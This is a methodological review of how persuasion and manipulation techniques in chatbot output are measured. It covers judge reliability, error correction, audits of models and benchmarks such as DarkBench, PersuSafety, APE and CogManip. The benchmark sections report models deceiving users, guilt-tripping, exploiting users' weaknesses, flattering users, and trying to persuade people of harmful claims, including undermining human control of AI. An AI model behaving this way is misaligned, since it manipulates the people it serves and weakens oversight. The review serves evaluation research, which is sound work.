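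This is also the likely reason for the gap between 0.597 and 0.847 in the Northwestern and Washington audit. Suppose one annotator marks time pressure in a single response out of 53 and the other never marks it. They agree on 52 of 53 responses, but kappa for that technique is 0. An average over techniques gives this zero the same weight as the kappa for logical appeal, which is very common. When the decisions are pooled, common techniques have the most influence on the result. The pooled value is the better guide to how consistent the labels are overall, but it is a poor guide to how consistent they are for authority appeals, social proof or urgency. For those, a reader would need the kappa for each technique and the number of cases behind it.

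### How reliable LLM judges are

People often disagree when labeling persuasion, which limits how closely a judge can match their labels. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students read dialogues and decided whether each contained manipulation and, if so, which kind. Their agreement was 0.429 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to spot but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

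Recent LLM judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two people labelled the persuasion strategies in 100 items and reached a pooled kappa of 0.660. GPT-5.1 scored 0.570 against one of them and 0.735 against the other. A second model, GLM-5.2, relabelled the whole collection and agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.817, higher than the agreement between the two people. The models may have applied the codebook more consistently, or they may share labelling tendencies that people don't have. Agreement between models can't show which explanation is right, so a second LLM is a poor substitute for human labels.

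The categories themselves cause some of the difficulty. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when users disagree with them. Its validation was larger than most, with one expert labelling 320 responses and another independently labelling 100 of them. The judge had four options for describing what happened to the chatbot's original claim, and it matched the two experts' shared answer only 44.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% when the options were reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped the claim. For persuasion, this suggests that a judge may recognise social influence more reliably than it can tell social proof from an injunctive norm.

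The measured rate of a technique can differ about threefold depending on which model labels the conversations. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three open models label 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to talk another into donating to Save the Children, using the same prompt and the same 41 strategies. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Qwen3 found guilt induction in 104 conversations (about 10%), while Mistral Small found it in 35 and Phi-4 in 36 (about 3.5% each). Only 16 conversations received that label from all three.

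An expert who reviewed 100 of Qwen3's labels accepted 84, but checking existing labels is an easier test to pass than comparing them with labels assigned blind. Each turn could have only one label. Petrova and colleagues give "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" as a typical guilt appeal. It is arguably urgent too, but it can't count as both. Qwen3 labelled only 17 of 10,600 turns as urgency and 2 as scarcity, and the real numbers may well be higher.

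### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, researchers can estimate the true rate from the observed one. They need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of responses with a cue that it flags (the same thing as recall), and its specificity, which is the share of responses without a cue that it leaves alone. The judge's flags are a mixture of real cues and false alarms:

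observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for LLM judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

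When DeepMind gave its model a goal but no instruction to manipulate, the judge flagged 8.8% of responses. Suppose the judge correctly flags 80% of responses that contain a cue (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The corrected rate is then (0.088 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.1%. In 1,000 responses, about 51 would contain a cue, and the judge would flag 41 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 949 responses without a cue, so more than half of its 88 flags would be wrong.

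With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 20% and understates any above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same reversal in online content moderation. The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models. If the judge flagged a second model at 17.6%, exactly twice the first model's rate, the corrected figure would be 16.8%, more than three times the first model's corrected rate of 5.1%.

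For rare cues, the result depends mostly on specificity. The table keeps the observed rate at 8.8% and the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9% |
| 0.98 | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | Below zero |

The correction gives an impossible negative rate when the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, according to *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). In practice, either the assumed specificity is wrong or the sample is too small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 has a denominator of 0.1 (0.55 + 0.55 − 1), so every error in the numerator becomes ten times larger.

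Researchers estimate a judge's error rates from samples, which adds uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of peer-review comments and correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The second result gives a specificity of 0.968, but with only 94 pairs the true value could plausibly be from about 0.91 to 0.99. If a persuasion judge had the same test results and flagged 8.8% of responses, the true rate could be anything from roughly zero to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the peer-review study repeats the correction for judge error 10,000 times with resampled data and reports the spread.

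DeepMind's figures show that error rates from one set of texts may not apply to another. If its scores on the clear examples pool all eight cues, they imply a specificity of about 0.95 per cue. Assuming errors were independent across cues, the judge would wrongly flag about a third of responses that contain no cue. But it flagged only 1.9% of responses in synthetic control dialogues, where the model was helping someone decide, so it must be much more specific on ordinary text than on the validation examples. If this also holds for text written to persuade, which is less certain, the corrected 5.1% is too low for DeepMind's data.

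*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends estimating the error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the data. Rare cues require a large sample, since 500 random responses would contain only about five examples of a cue that appears in 1% of responses. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) therefore combined 10 flagged messages and 10 random ones for each code. For two sensitive codes, the researchers read every message the judge had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Reading every flagged message removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the judge missed.

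### What the percentage is a percentage of

How much the rate per conversation exceeds the rate per response depends on how the cues are spread across conversations. If 8.8% of responses contain a cue, each conversation has five responses, and the responses are independent, about 37% of conversations will contain at least one cue (1 − 0.912⁵). Without independence, the figure could range from 8.8%, if conversations with a cue had one in every response, to 44%, if no conversation had more than one response with a cue.

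In the donation conversations, Qwen3 found guilt in 129 of the persuaders' 10,600 turns (1.2%) and in 104 of the 1,017 conversations (10.2%). With about ten persuader turns per conversation, 12% of conversations would contain guilt if each turn were independent of the others. The actual figure is slightly lower because some persuaders used guilt more than once.

Longer responses have more room for persuasion techniques, so a model that writes 400-word replies will tend to have a higher rate per response than one that writes 40-word replies, even if its style is no more persuasive. When researchers compare chatbots with people, or one chatbot with another, it is useful to also report a rate per thousand words.

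A cue's share of all cues describes its place in the mix of techniques, but users' exposure depends on its rate, or how often it appears in responses. DeepMind reports both kinds of figure, and its chart of individual cues uses shares. Suppose a judge finds 110 cues in 1,000 responses and 11 of them are false urgency. Urgency makes up 10% of the cues but appears in at most 1.1% of the responses. If new instructions raised the total to 400 cues in another 1,000 responses, with 20 of them false urgency, its share would fall to 5% even though it had become nearly twice as common.

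A technique may still occur at a low rate when a judge finds no examples of it. If a judge finds no manufactured urgency in 500 responses, researchers can rule out rates above roughly 0.6% with 95% confidence, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of responses. In a product that sends a million replies a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 replies a day with manufactured urgency.

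This limit assumes that the responses are independent, which is doubtful if they come from 100 conversations of five responses each. It also assumes that the judge misses nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports recall of around 0.2 for judges that looked for faults in automated agents handling customers' transactions. With a judge like that, zero flags in 500 responses would rule out only rates above about 3%. If nobody has measured the judge's recall on human-labelled examples, zero flags set no limit.

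### When explanation counts as persuasion

Poungpeth and colleagues' 40 techniques include logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion, which their prompt presents to the judge as broad categories. One example in the prompt labels an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. Another labels the question of why someone wants to quit smoking now as "reflective thinking", and agreement that deaths from smoking are common as "confirmation bias". It would be hard to write a useful answer about smoking without any of these, which helps explain why the judge found a technique in nearly every response.

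Explanations change people's minds, so a list that left out good arguments would miss much of how models influence users. But if including them means that nearly every response contains at least one technique, the total can hardly rise when an operator tells the model to be persuasive, and readers can't use it to tell a pushy model from a helpful one. They can also easily confuse it with DeepMind's overall rate, which covers only manipulative cues.

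Petrova and colleagues gave their judges nine extra labels for ordinary conversation, such as greetings and practical arrangements, and Qwen3 assigned 44% of turns to them. Narrower definitions can also help separate persuasion from ordinary conversation. Frantzi and colleagues count a question as a rhetorical technique only if it assumes a premise and leads the user to confirm it. Their evidence category is less strict and covers any fact or example the user hadn't mentioned.

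Researchers could also run the judge on text that isn't meant to persuade, such as instructions for assembling a wardrobe. If it labels most of these texts as containing logical appeals, it is applying that label to explanation in general. The rates for authority appeals, social proof and urgency could still be informative if researchers report them separately.

### Judges that label their own model's text

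Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in the Northwestern and Washington audit and also one of the five models audited. It might miss techniques phrased in the way it usually writes, or detect them more readily than those in other models' responses. Either bias would distort the comparison between models, and the validation can't rule it out because it covered only 53 responses, or about eleven per model.

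Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label conversations with GPT-4o, to reduce the risk that the judge and the model would share biases. When an audit covers the major developers, there may be no fully independent judge. Researchers can then use judges from two developers and see whether the ranking of models changes, or check the judge against human labels separately for each model.

### Checking facts before calling urgency "manufactured"

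A count of "false urgency", such as DeepMind's, measures only urgent wording unless someone checks whether the deadlines are real. When DeepMind gave the model only a goal, its instructions forbade the model to invent information. Such instructions make false deadlines less likely, but they don't show that every deadline was true.

Researchers can often check whether a deadline in a model's output is real. In a simulation, they write the operator's instructions, so they know whether the model was given a deadline. In a real product, they can look up the closing date of an offer or a public consultation. Authority appeals and social proof also need to be checked, and it is usually easier to find out whether a named expert exists than how many neighbours have switched electricity supplier.

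Researchers won't be able to verify some claims, so they can report the count as a range. Suppose a judge marks urgent wording in 40 responses. A researcher finds that 25 of the deadlines are real and 5 are false, and can't verify the other 10. The researcher can accurately report that 40 responses used urgent wording and that between 5 and 15 used manufactured urgency.

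## Audits of text that models produce

Language models mostly explain when nobody asks them to persuade, and they put very little time pressure on users. Authority appeals and social proof are common when researchers ask the models to argue for one side. The rates differ widely between audits, partly because the researchers asked for different kinds of text.

### Everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues studied "spontaneous persuasion", their name for persuasion techniques that appear when a user only wants information or advice. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years, and another was whether using a certain promotion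 service could get a YouTube channel suspended.

A language model simulated users in 15 styles, which included asking for facts, venting, arguing and telling anecdotes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 wrote the chatbot's replies, with either a neutral prompt or an instruction to persuade. The 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two prompts gave 6,000 conversations.

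The judge found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model responses, but Zeng and colleagues' list counts ordinary explanation as persuasion. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of responses, and framing, which presents a situation in a particular light, appeared in 34.3%. The other four of the six most common techniques were reflective thinking (questions that prompt users to examine their own reasons), encouragement, evidence-based persuasion and positive emotional appeals.

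Authority appeals and social proof are not among these six. Poungpeth and colleagues don't state how often the models used them, and their charts show only differences between groups. But encouragement, one of the six, appeared in 19.6% of responses, so expert endorsement, authority endorsement, social proof and supply scarcity must each have appeared in fewer.

Time pressure and injunctive norms were "rare or absent" in the models' text. Threats were the only technique that the judge found in human replies but never in the models', so it must have found time pressure in model text at least once.

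The questions, such as why gluten intolerance has become more common, gave the models little reason to hurry anyone. A near-zero rate of manufactured urgency on such questions is weak evidence about how a model would behave if an operator had it sell subscriptions.

The simulation may also have missed what models do when a user keeps resisting, because the simulated user left once it had the information it wanted. If all 7,657 responses come from the 3,000 conversations with the neutral prompt, the average conversation had only about 2.6 responses. That prompt also asked the model to write the next response an "AI" would make, so the model might have written what it expects a typical chatbot to say instead of answering as it would answer a user.

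The persuasion techniques that models used depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Logical appeal appeared in 82.0% of responses to questions asking for simple explanations, 78.0% of those about marketing and 75.9% of those about politics. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of responses, and the models also affirmed and complimented users more. Each figure is based on only ten Reddit posts, so a different sample could change it.

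The user's style mattered less. Compliments were 16.4 percentage points more common when users told anecdotes, and evidence was 11.8 points more common when they asked factual questions. But logical appeal was the most common technique for every style.

The models also differed in which techniques they favored. Compared with the average, Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 points more often, GPT-5 used framing 8.3 points more often, and Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals 11.1 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a high rate of reciprocity, which may partly be because it also served as the judge. Poungpeth and colleagues take the differences as evidence that a developer's training choices shape how a model persuades. If they are right, people seeking emotional support will, without choosing it, get more affirmation from Qwen3 than from Claude Sonnet 4.

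### Models compared with people on Reddit

The team also labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments on the same Reddit posts, and 63.4% contained at least one technique. The table compares these human comments with model responses under both prompts. Some of the table's figures were calculated from differences reported in the audit.

| Technique | Models, neutral prompt | Models, instructed to persuade | People on Reddit |
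|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | Not stated | 10.5% |

Only part of the gap in logical appeal comes from the many Reddit comments that contain no technique. Without those comments, logical appeal appears in about 36% of the human comments (22.6 / 63.4), still about half the models' rate.

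Negative emotional appeals were 10.3 points more common in people's comments than in model text, and testimonials from non-experts were 7.8 points more common. A typical testimonial would be a commenter's account of how she finally managed to sleep. A chatbot has no such experience and would have to make one up.

Upvoted Reddit comments are an odd standard for human advice, however, because readers upvote jokes as well as help, and a one-line comment has less room for persuasion techniques than a long chatbot reply. The judge was also less reliable on Reddit comments, with an "accuracy@3" of 73.3%, compared with 98.1% on model responses. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the whole gap in logical appeal, but they could easily affect smaller differences, such as the 7.8 points for testimonials, which correspond to about 29 comments.

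An earlier comparison with Reddit also found more labelled features in model text, although it used a very different list. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) examined counter-arguments to posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every message from Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the title. Human comments were spread more evenly over the categories. In the comments that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second least common category.

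### What changes when researchers ask for persuasion

In the second half of their simulation, Poungpeth and colleagues instructed the models to convince users that the models' answers were correct. Logical appeal and framing, already the two most common techniques, became even more common. Reflective thinking fell from about 21% of responses to 3.7%, as the models apparently told users what to think instead of asking for their views. For every model except Qwen3, the use of at least one technique rose by more than 20 points.

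Only the persuasive prompt told the model that it was "an expert in the field of simplifying complex information", and that role alone might lead a model to explain more. A researcher could separate this effect from that of the request to persuade by adding a third condition that keeps the expert role but leaves out the request.

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that earlier research on deliberately persuasive models "bears little resemblance" to everyday conversations. Their figures only partly support this, since the same two techniques rank highest under both prompts. The clearest difference is the loss of reflective questions. They give no figures for how the instruction changed authority appeals, social proof or urgency.

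Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues give figures for these, but for 12 older models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, dating from 2023 and 2024. They prompted the models for either emotional or rational arguments that would change someone's mind about a controversial subject, such as the death penalty, abortion, illegal immigration or climate change. The prompts included the person's gender and personality.

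The team labelled 517 of the responses and counted a response as containing one of Cialdini's six principles if at least three of the four annotators marked that principle.

| Principle | Share of the 517 responses |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% |
| Authority | 45.6% |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% |
| Liking | 27.1% |
| Scarcity | 8.3% |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% |

Commitment and consistency is the appeal to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done.

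The paper describes appeals to authority as rare in one passage and common in another because the passages cover different prompts. Most models rarely used authority when the prompt asked for emotional arguments, and most used it often when the prompt asked for rational ones. The overall rate of 45.6% therefore describes neither group well. For instance, if the groups were equal in size and authority appeared in 10% of the emotional responses, it would appear in about 81% of the rational ones.

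Some models did not follow this pattern. Mistral's models used both authority and social proof whichever prompt they received, and Claude 3 Opus used authority even in emotional arguments. Meta's models used social proof more in emotional arguments and authority more in rational ones. OpenAI's models relied mainly on commitment and consistency for emotional arguments and on social proof for rational ones.

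These comparisons are based on few responses. Claude 3 Sonnet produced no emotional arguments, which leaves 23 combinations of model and prompt, with an average of about 22 responses each. A single response can therefore shift a model's rate by four or five percentage points.

Scarcity was more common in emotional arguments, especially from Anthropic's models. The text is unclear about Claude 3 Opus's rational arguments. It states in one place that the model used scarcity more than any other principle, but elsewhere that it relied mainly on authority and that all the models rarely used scarcity. The first of these statements may mean that Claude 3 Opus used scarcity more than the other models did.

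Some of the scarcity labels may mark honest warnings, for instance that time is running out to limit climate change.

The models' style also did not always match the instructions. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues ran the responses through software that counts words in psychological categories. Words associated with thinking, such as those expressing insight or certainty, were generally more common in the emotional arguments than in the rational ones, and words associated with anger were more common in the rational ones. An auditor therefore could not assume that a text was calm just because the operator had asked for "rational" persuasion.

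The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for arguments to change someone's mind without specifying a style, but they did not label those responses for Cialdini's principles. The study shows how the mix of techniques depends on the kind of persuasion a prompt requests, but it has no figures for the same models when nobody asks them to persuade.

### Scoring persuasiveness without naming techniques

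Some researchers measure persuasive language without a list of techniques. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) showed people two versions of a text and asked which used more persuasive language, and by how much. They argue that comparing texts is easier than assigning fine-grained labels, and that no list of fallacies can be complete if it has to cover everything from news to charity appeals.

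The source texts were short and likely to be persuasive already, including clickbait, propaganda in news articles, presidential debates and requests for donations. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrote each text to be either more or less persuasive. Three annotators then chose the more persuasive version in each of the 2,697 resulting pairs and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

These ratings become the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the annotator chose the rewrite. The pair's score is the average. If the three annotators found the rewrite heavily, moderately and marginally more persuasive, the score is (−3 − 2 − 1) / 3, or −2. A score near zero can mean either that the two texts were similarly persuasive or that the annotators disagreed.

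Pauli and colleagues then trained a smaller language model to predict the scores. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. The difference in length between the two texts alone reached only 0.388, so the model did more than rate longer texts as more persuasive.

The team used this scoring model to test five language models on 200 new texts. All five could make a text more or less persuasive on request. When asked only to paraphrase, each made the texts less persuasive on average. Human annotators confirmed this for Llama 3, scoring the originals as more persuasive than its paraphrases by an average of 1.13.

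The original texts were already persuasive, so a plain paraphrase had more persuasive language to lose than to add. The result therefore doesn't show that models tone down whatever they rewrite. It is also compatible with finding a persuasion technique in nearly every chatbot response, since a paraphrase can drop the original's exclamation marks and still contain a logical appeal.

When the system prompt told Llama 3 that it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its paraphrases were typically more persuasive than the originals, although the request was only to paraphrase. It wrote much less persuasively as a journalist for a scientific magazine. When its role was a right-wing politician, its paraphrases were more persuasive the more extreme the role was. An operator can therefore make a model more persuasive without mentioning persuasion, and searching its instructions for words such as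 "persuade" or "convince" would miss this.

A single score doesn't show what made the text more persuasive. The tabloid version might have added an expert, a deadline or just stronger adjectives. Pauli and colleagues suggest combining their method with finer categories to find out.

### Advice about religion from newer models

Few counts of persuasion techniques exist yet for models released in 2026. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports a small one as part of a larger study of 20 models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. The study covered 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism, and collected 3,640 responses.

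Human raters scored 28 of the responses for how strongly they encouraged or discouraged the change, and highlighted the passages that most influenced their scores. One researcher then looked for Cialdini's principles in those passages. Commitment and consistency appeared in 23 of the 28 responses, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. Scarcity, reciprocity and unity did not appear.

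In one of the published excerpts, GPT 5.4 discouraged urgency, telling a Hindu who was considering Sikhism, "You do not need to decide immediately."

These numbers are only a rough guide to the newer models. The researchers chose four responses for each point on a seven-point scale, so strongly worded advice is far more common in their sample than it would be in a random one. Even in a random sample, finding no scarcity appeals in 28 responses would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

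The authority label was also broad. Israelsen and colleagues applied it to references to scholars, scripture, documented evidence and trusted religious leaders. In one excerpt they gave this label, Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic with doubts talk to "spiritual leaders or mentors". This suggestion sends the user to an authority but doesn't use anyone's standing to support a claim. A narrower definition would probably have given fewer than 17.

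### Why the rates for social proof disagree

The three counts of techniques give very different pictures of social proof.

| Study | What the models had to do | Authority | Social proof | Urgency or scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Answer everyday questions | Under 19.6% for each of two labels | Under 19.6% | Time pressure rare or absent |
| Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues | Change someone's mind | 45.6% | 59% | 8.3% |
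| Israelsen and colleagues | Comment on a change of religion | 61% | 32% | 0% |

The most obvious difference between the studies is the instruction. Pointing out that most people agree is useful for winning someone over on the death penalty, but not for explaining gluten intolerance. The studies also used different models, subjects, lists and samples, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the instruction.

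The subject alone can greatly change how often models use a persuasion technique. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which some AI agents had to persuade others about 55 policy statements. The same classifier labelled all the persuaders' messages, so differences between subjects can't come from different lists of techniques or different annotators. The classifier detected appeals to authority in 81% of messages about technology and AI policy and 78% of those about economic policy, but in only 7% of those about cultural and social norms, where the persuaders relied on liking and commitment instead.

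The difference makes sense, because there are more studies to cite about taxes than about good manners. Within a single subject, switching models or adding an opposing persuader to the network changed the mix of techniques much less than changing the subject did. If social proof depends on the subject even half as much, the choice of subject could account for the entire gap between 32% and 59%. But these agents were trying to persuade other agents, and the simulation does not show how they would write to people.

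The lists also define social proof differently. Zeng and colleagues' list has separate labels for social proof, testimonials from non-experts and injunctive norms. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) groups all three under one heading. With that grouping, the social proof count would rise more for the Reddit comments than for the models' responses, because people used more testimonials. A study that uses Cialdini's six principles has no separate category for testimonials either, so its annotators might well count them as social proof.

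The same label can cover sentences with different purposes. Poungpeth and colleagues open with a fictional exchange in which a chatbot tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which they call social proof. Israelsen and colleagues give the same label to "Struggling with faith is a common experience." Both sentences reassure users that they are not alone, and neither presents a choice as right because most people have made it. The social proof counted in supportive conversations may therefore be mostly reassurance, while in arguments about the death penalty the majority view is more likely to be given as a reason to agree.

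Finally, the percentages have different denominators. For the everyday conversations, each percentage is a share of single replies, which could each get at most three labels. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues counted principles in whole persuasive texts, which often contained several arguments, and their annotators could mark all six principles, so a passing mention of what most people think was more likely to count.

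In the agent simulation, authority made up 23.4% of the labels given to GPT-4o's persuaders when they faced an opponent. This figure can't be compared directly with the 81% of messages about technology policy that appealed to authority, because it is a share of labels rather than messages.

Audit results also depend on which text the auditor reads. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* compares the persuaders' written plans with the messages they then posted. Only 72.7% of the persuasion principles in the plans also appeared in the messages, and social proof and commitment were most often missing. An auditor who labelled a model's plans would therefore count more social proof than its readers saw.

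## Benchmarks that test whether a model will manipulate

A manipulation benchmark has fixed prompts and a scoring rule, so researchers can compare many models on the same test. Most of the prompts are built to provoke manipulation, so the scores will usually be higher than the rates that audits estimate for ordinary conversations.

### Prompts that tempt a model

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of dark patterns to chatbots in *DarkBench*. They wrote some prompts by hand and generated the rest with language models, for a total of 660 prompts in six categories. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three LLM judges labelled the answers.

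| Category | What the prompts ask for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Better grammar in a stated opinion (a change of meaning counts) | 79% |
| User retention | Friendship and emotional support | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful text, such as praise of starvation diets | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | The model's own personality or values | 35% |
| Brand bias | A comparison of chatbots or AI companies | 29% |
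| Sycophancy | Agreement with a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience | 13% |

Averaged over the categories, the models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

These results depend heavily on the prompts. In one user-retention prompt, a user says they have had a rough day and could really use a friend. The judges' instructions count any attempt to foster a sense of friendship that might increase usage, so a reply that is only kind could count. The sneaking rate is also less certain than it looks, because the judges' agreement with human labels was only 0.42 to 0.56 on Cohen's kappa.

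DarkBench has no category for authority appeals, social proof or urgency. One of its prompts is a request for an essay in which a hypothetical doctor recommends extreme fasting, but DarkBench classifies it as harmful generation and does not label the false authority separately.

### Accepting a task and choosing the tactics

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks separately at whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task and which tactics it uses if it accepts. Their benchmark, PersuSafety, has 472 unethical tasks, such as selling a questionable financial plan by overstating its returns, and 100 ethically neutral ones.

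One language model plays the persuader and another, usually GPT-4o, plays the target. The persuader's prompt contains its goal, the facts it has reason to hide, and a list of 15 unethical strategies it can use. The conversation ends when the target accepts or after 15 turns. Human annotators decide whether the persuader refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores each strategy as 0 (absent), 1 (unclear) or 2 (clearly present).

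The list includes manufactured urgency as "false scarcity", which the paper defines as a false sense of urgency or scarcity that pressures people into quick decisions. The judge receives the true facts of the case as well as the conversation, so it can sometimes tell an invented deadline from a real one. "Misrepresentation of expertise" covers a persuader who pretends to be an expert, but citing an expert who doesn't exist would presumably count as "deceptive information". The list has no category for social proof, although "playing on identity" includes using a person's sense of belonging to make them conform.

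Of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks and Mistral 7B accepted most of them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did accept a task, it used unethical strategies heavily. Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common strategies for most models. Overwhelming information and cult tactics were the rarest, and false scarcity fell in between.

The models also used such strategies for neutral goals, and used them more when they had information about the target's weaknesses. On neutral tasks, that information raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. Liu and colleagues conclude that models exploit vulnerabilities. But the published prompt instructs the persuader to "carefully utilize" what it has been told about the target's weaknesses, so part of the increase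 may come from following that instruction.

The scoring probably raises the figures somewhat, since the judge's instructions tell it not to miss any unethical strategy. An average of 1 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the strategy was clearly present in half the conversations or that the judge was unsure about all of them.

### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) score a model's attempts to persuade, regardless of success. They argue that an attempt that fails with one person may work on another, so trying to recruit someone to a terrorist group is dangerous whatever the outcome.

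The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and "non-controversially harmful" acts such as mass murder and human trafficking. For each statement, the model being tested gets a system prompt with instructions to persuade a user of it. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. Another copy of GPT-4o labels each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, and a smaller model checks for refusals.

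On a sample of replies, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.66). Kowal and colleagues also had it rate the strength of each attempt to persuade. On a 100-point scale, its ratings matched the intended strength at most 2% of the time, so the researchers kept the yes-or-no label.

The newest scores are in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the non-controversially harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro tried on about 90% of them at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. In the earlier paper, GPT-4o tried on 59%, although it refused every time a user directly asked for help with the same acts.

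GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused far less often elsewhere, declining only 15% to 20% of the requests about conspiracies and human control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may refuse even less often. Begmuratov, in *reproducing farais study on llms*, tested four of them on 100 conspiracy statements and found attempts to persuade on 85% to 100% of the statements.

APE does not label techniques, so a reply counts as an attempt to persuade whether it relies on a sound argument, an invented doctor or a false deadline. It counts attempts to persuade users of harmless statements, such as "cake is better than pie", in the same way. The harm lies mostly in the outcome, not the method. A low APE score is therefore weak evidence that a model sells software honestly.

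### Benchmarks that name the techniques

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) covers all three techniques, listing authority bias, social proof and scarcity framing among eight psychological mechanisms. But the benchmark tests whether a model recognises manipulation in someone else's text. Each of its 401 examples pairs a user's instruction with a harmful reply and a safe one, and the model must judge whether the harmful reply is safe and what kind of harm it does.

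The main detection scores of six models ranged from 71.8 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 89.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy was lowest for harm to users' autonomy, at 71.4%. Asif and colleagues break the results down by type of harm, not by mechanism, so they give no separate score for scarcity framing. A model could do well on the safe-or-unsafe question by calling everything unsafe, because the question is asked only about harmful replies.

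*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own writing by running 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 1,000 four-turn conversations on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. A hidden "pressure prompt" set the assistant's main objective. GPT-4o played the user, and a GPT-4o judge scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10.

"Authority faking" and "false urgency" each averaged below 1. Three strategies averaged above 3, including a form of sycophancy and "tactical deception". Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150, higher than the other nine models. The judge also read the model's private reasoning, so a score may partly reflect plans that the user never saw.

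| Benchmark | Authority appeal | Social proof | Manufactured urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | None | None | None |
| PersuSafety | Misrepresentation of expertise | None | False scarcity |
| APE | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| DarkPatterns-LLM (recognition only) | Authority bias | Social proof | Scarcity framing |
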